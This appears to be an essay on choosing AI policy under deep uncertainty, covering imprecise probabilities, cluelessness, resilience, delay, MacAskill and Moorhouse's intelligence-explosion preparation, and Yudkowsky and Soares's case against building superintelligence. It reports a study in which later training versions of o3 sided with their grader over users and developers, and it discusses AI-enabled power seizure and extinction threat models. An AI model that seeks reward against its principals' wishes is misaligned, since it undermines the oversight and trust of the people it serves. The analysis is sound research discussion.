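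Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee $5. But someone who gives rain an inexact probability of 10% to 80% may refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders of inexact probabilities reply that such a person can anticipate both bets and plan her choices together.

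The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that a question can be hard without being impossible to answer reasonably. He is often unsure what would be best, but he thinks we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad, and that we should trust this judgement more than the premises of any argument against it. A commenter replied that the survivors might build a more peaceful world, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell over someone who judged the opposite. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask this about every philosophical question. His view seems right about nuclear war, but many choices about AI are closer to the questions he admits are hard.

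In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a contest for essays against cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 entries and that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". The judges were not neutral, since they included Mogensen and Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the argument that the essays opposed.

The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people with inexact probabilities can at least rule some options out. Suppose the evidence allows two forecasts. Policy A is worth 100 on the first and 0 on the second, policy B is the reverse, and a half-measure, C, is worth 40 on both. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 50 on average on either forecast, so nobody should choose C. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, liked the argument but objected that the best option on one forecast may be terrible on another. His example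 was someone who stays at a relatively responsible AI lab when she could leave and campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the third row of the table, this gives (51 − 50) ÷ (11 + 0), or 0.09, which is faint support for tests. Clifton worried that nobody can say where such ranges end. If the range in this example ran from 38% to 60%, the result would be −0.09, which counts faintly against tests.

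Another option is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea and concludes that it favours near-term aims over long-term ones. Near-term aims may be enough to justify planning for AI. If a superhuman mind killed everyone in the 2030s, most of the victims would be people alive today. The case for saving them holds whatever happens over the next million years, provided we know which plans would save them.

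### Resilience and delay

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely as little as possible on forecasts. They distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A fire brigade is useful even if nobody can predict which house will burn. For AI, this could mean giving public institutions more technical expertise, or helping programmers use AI to fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

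But resilience also depends on a prediction that the damage will be limited and slow enough for people to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. Resilience can't help people recover from extinction, and a country that needs two years to recover from each shock can cope with one every five years but not one every six months.

Delay is useful if people expect to learn something in the meantime. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being safe, in which case launching it is worth 100, and a 40% chance of being unsafe, in which case launching it is worth −100. Launching now is worth 20 on average. Waiting a year reduces the value by 5, whether or not the system is launched. If the owner learns during the year whether the system is safe, and launches it only if it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 on average. If the owner learns nothing, waiting is worth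 only 15. The owner should wait if the chance of finding out is more than one in eight. Someone who believes that nothing can be learned before the launch does not have this reason to wait.

The most serious objection to delay is that rivals may not join in. Delay would also postpone better medicine, which might save some of the roughly 60 million people who die every year.

### Preparing for particular challenges

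William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think people can predict some specific problems well enough to start working on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In this version, the United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed, so they would have much less time for each decision.

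Some work, such as searching for drugs by hand, can wait because superhuman AI will soon do it better. But efforts to prevent a seizure of power need to start earlier, because a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and it would then control the more capable systems that could have helped to remove it.

Other opportunities will disappear once people know who has won. The United States and China might agree now that the winner will share what it gains. Suppose each values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A guaranteed fifth of everything is then worth 45% as much as having it all, while a one-in-five chance of having it all is worth only 20%. Both should accept such a deal beforehand, but the winner would have no incentive to honor the deal afterwards unless something bound it to.

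This approach requires knowing roughly what order things will happen in, particularly which problems will come before AI that can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the main developments in their compressed decade would have surprised even people trying hard to predict them. Acting early can also make a mistake hard to undo. They note that the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. That is a good reason to influence the next one, but a bad rule could last as long.

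Partly for these reasons, they also recommend measures that would help with problems nobody has thought of, such as AI tools that check arguments, and an agreed signal that the explosion has begun, for example when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Their advice on speed shows how hard it is to know even whether to speed up or slow down. To make the fastest period of change more manageable, they suggest regulation that would slow AI development, but also speeding up research on algorithms now, so that there is less room for sudden improvement later.

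### Shaping the first systems' values

Like Bostrom, MacAskill and Moorhouse hope to influence the first superintelligence's goals. They point out that developers have to settle difficult cases in advance, such as what an AI told to obey both the American constitution and the president should do when the two conflict.

Like Bostrom's track hypothesis, this assumes that developers can install the values they intend and that those values will last. The evidence so far comes from weaker systems. If a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time on tests of that kind. They can't apply that figure to next year's model without assuming that the new model will behave the same way.

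Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the scores, but it didn't improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to quite different situations, depending on how developers teach it. In December, though, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts.

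An AI's loyalties also carry over more easily to a new situation than to a more capable version of the AI. Højmark and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the second case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is a single run, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume an early version's loyalties will last.

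A weak model may also be safe only because it is weak. In October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the judgment can't be assumed to hold for more capable models.

### Refusing to build

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence with anything like present methods. They reason that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, but what matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough to do so. They admit that nobody can predict the path to that point, but they think the outcome, human extinction, is easy to predict, much as a novice can be sure of losing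 to Deep Blue without foreseeing its moves.

The novice knows that Deep Blue is built to win, but nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need another premise, that almost any goals present training might produce would lead to human extinction. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would similarly satisfy its odd preferences in ways that had nothing to do with people, and would use up the resources people need to live.

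The best objection is that people might need very little from an AI. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that cared about us even slightly could let us keep our share while giving up almost nothing. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a billionaire with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally small part of his fortune. That is a good answer if the AI doesn't care about people at all. But some billionaires do give money to strangers, and the experiments on training are too few and their results too mixed to show whether developers would get an AI that cares about people.

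A government could refuse to allow superhuman AI without being as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares that it would end in disaster. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, even if they badly wanted to reach the destination. But most would want engineers to keep working on the aircraft, and would board it once they had good evidence that it was safe. For superhuman AI, that evidence would have to come from less capable systems.
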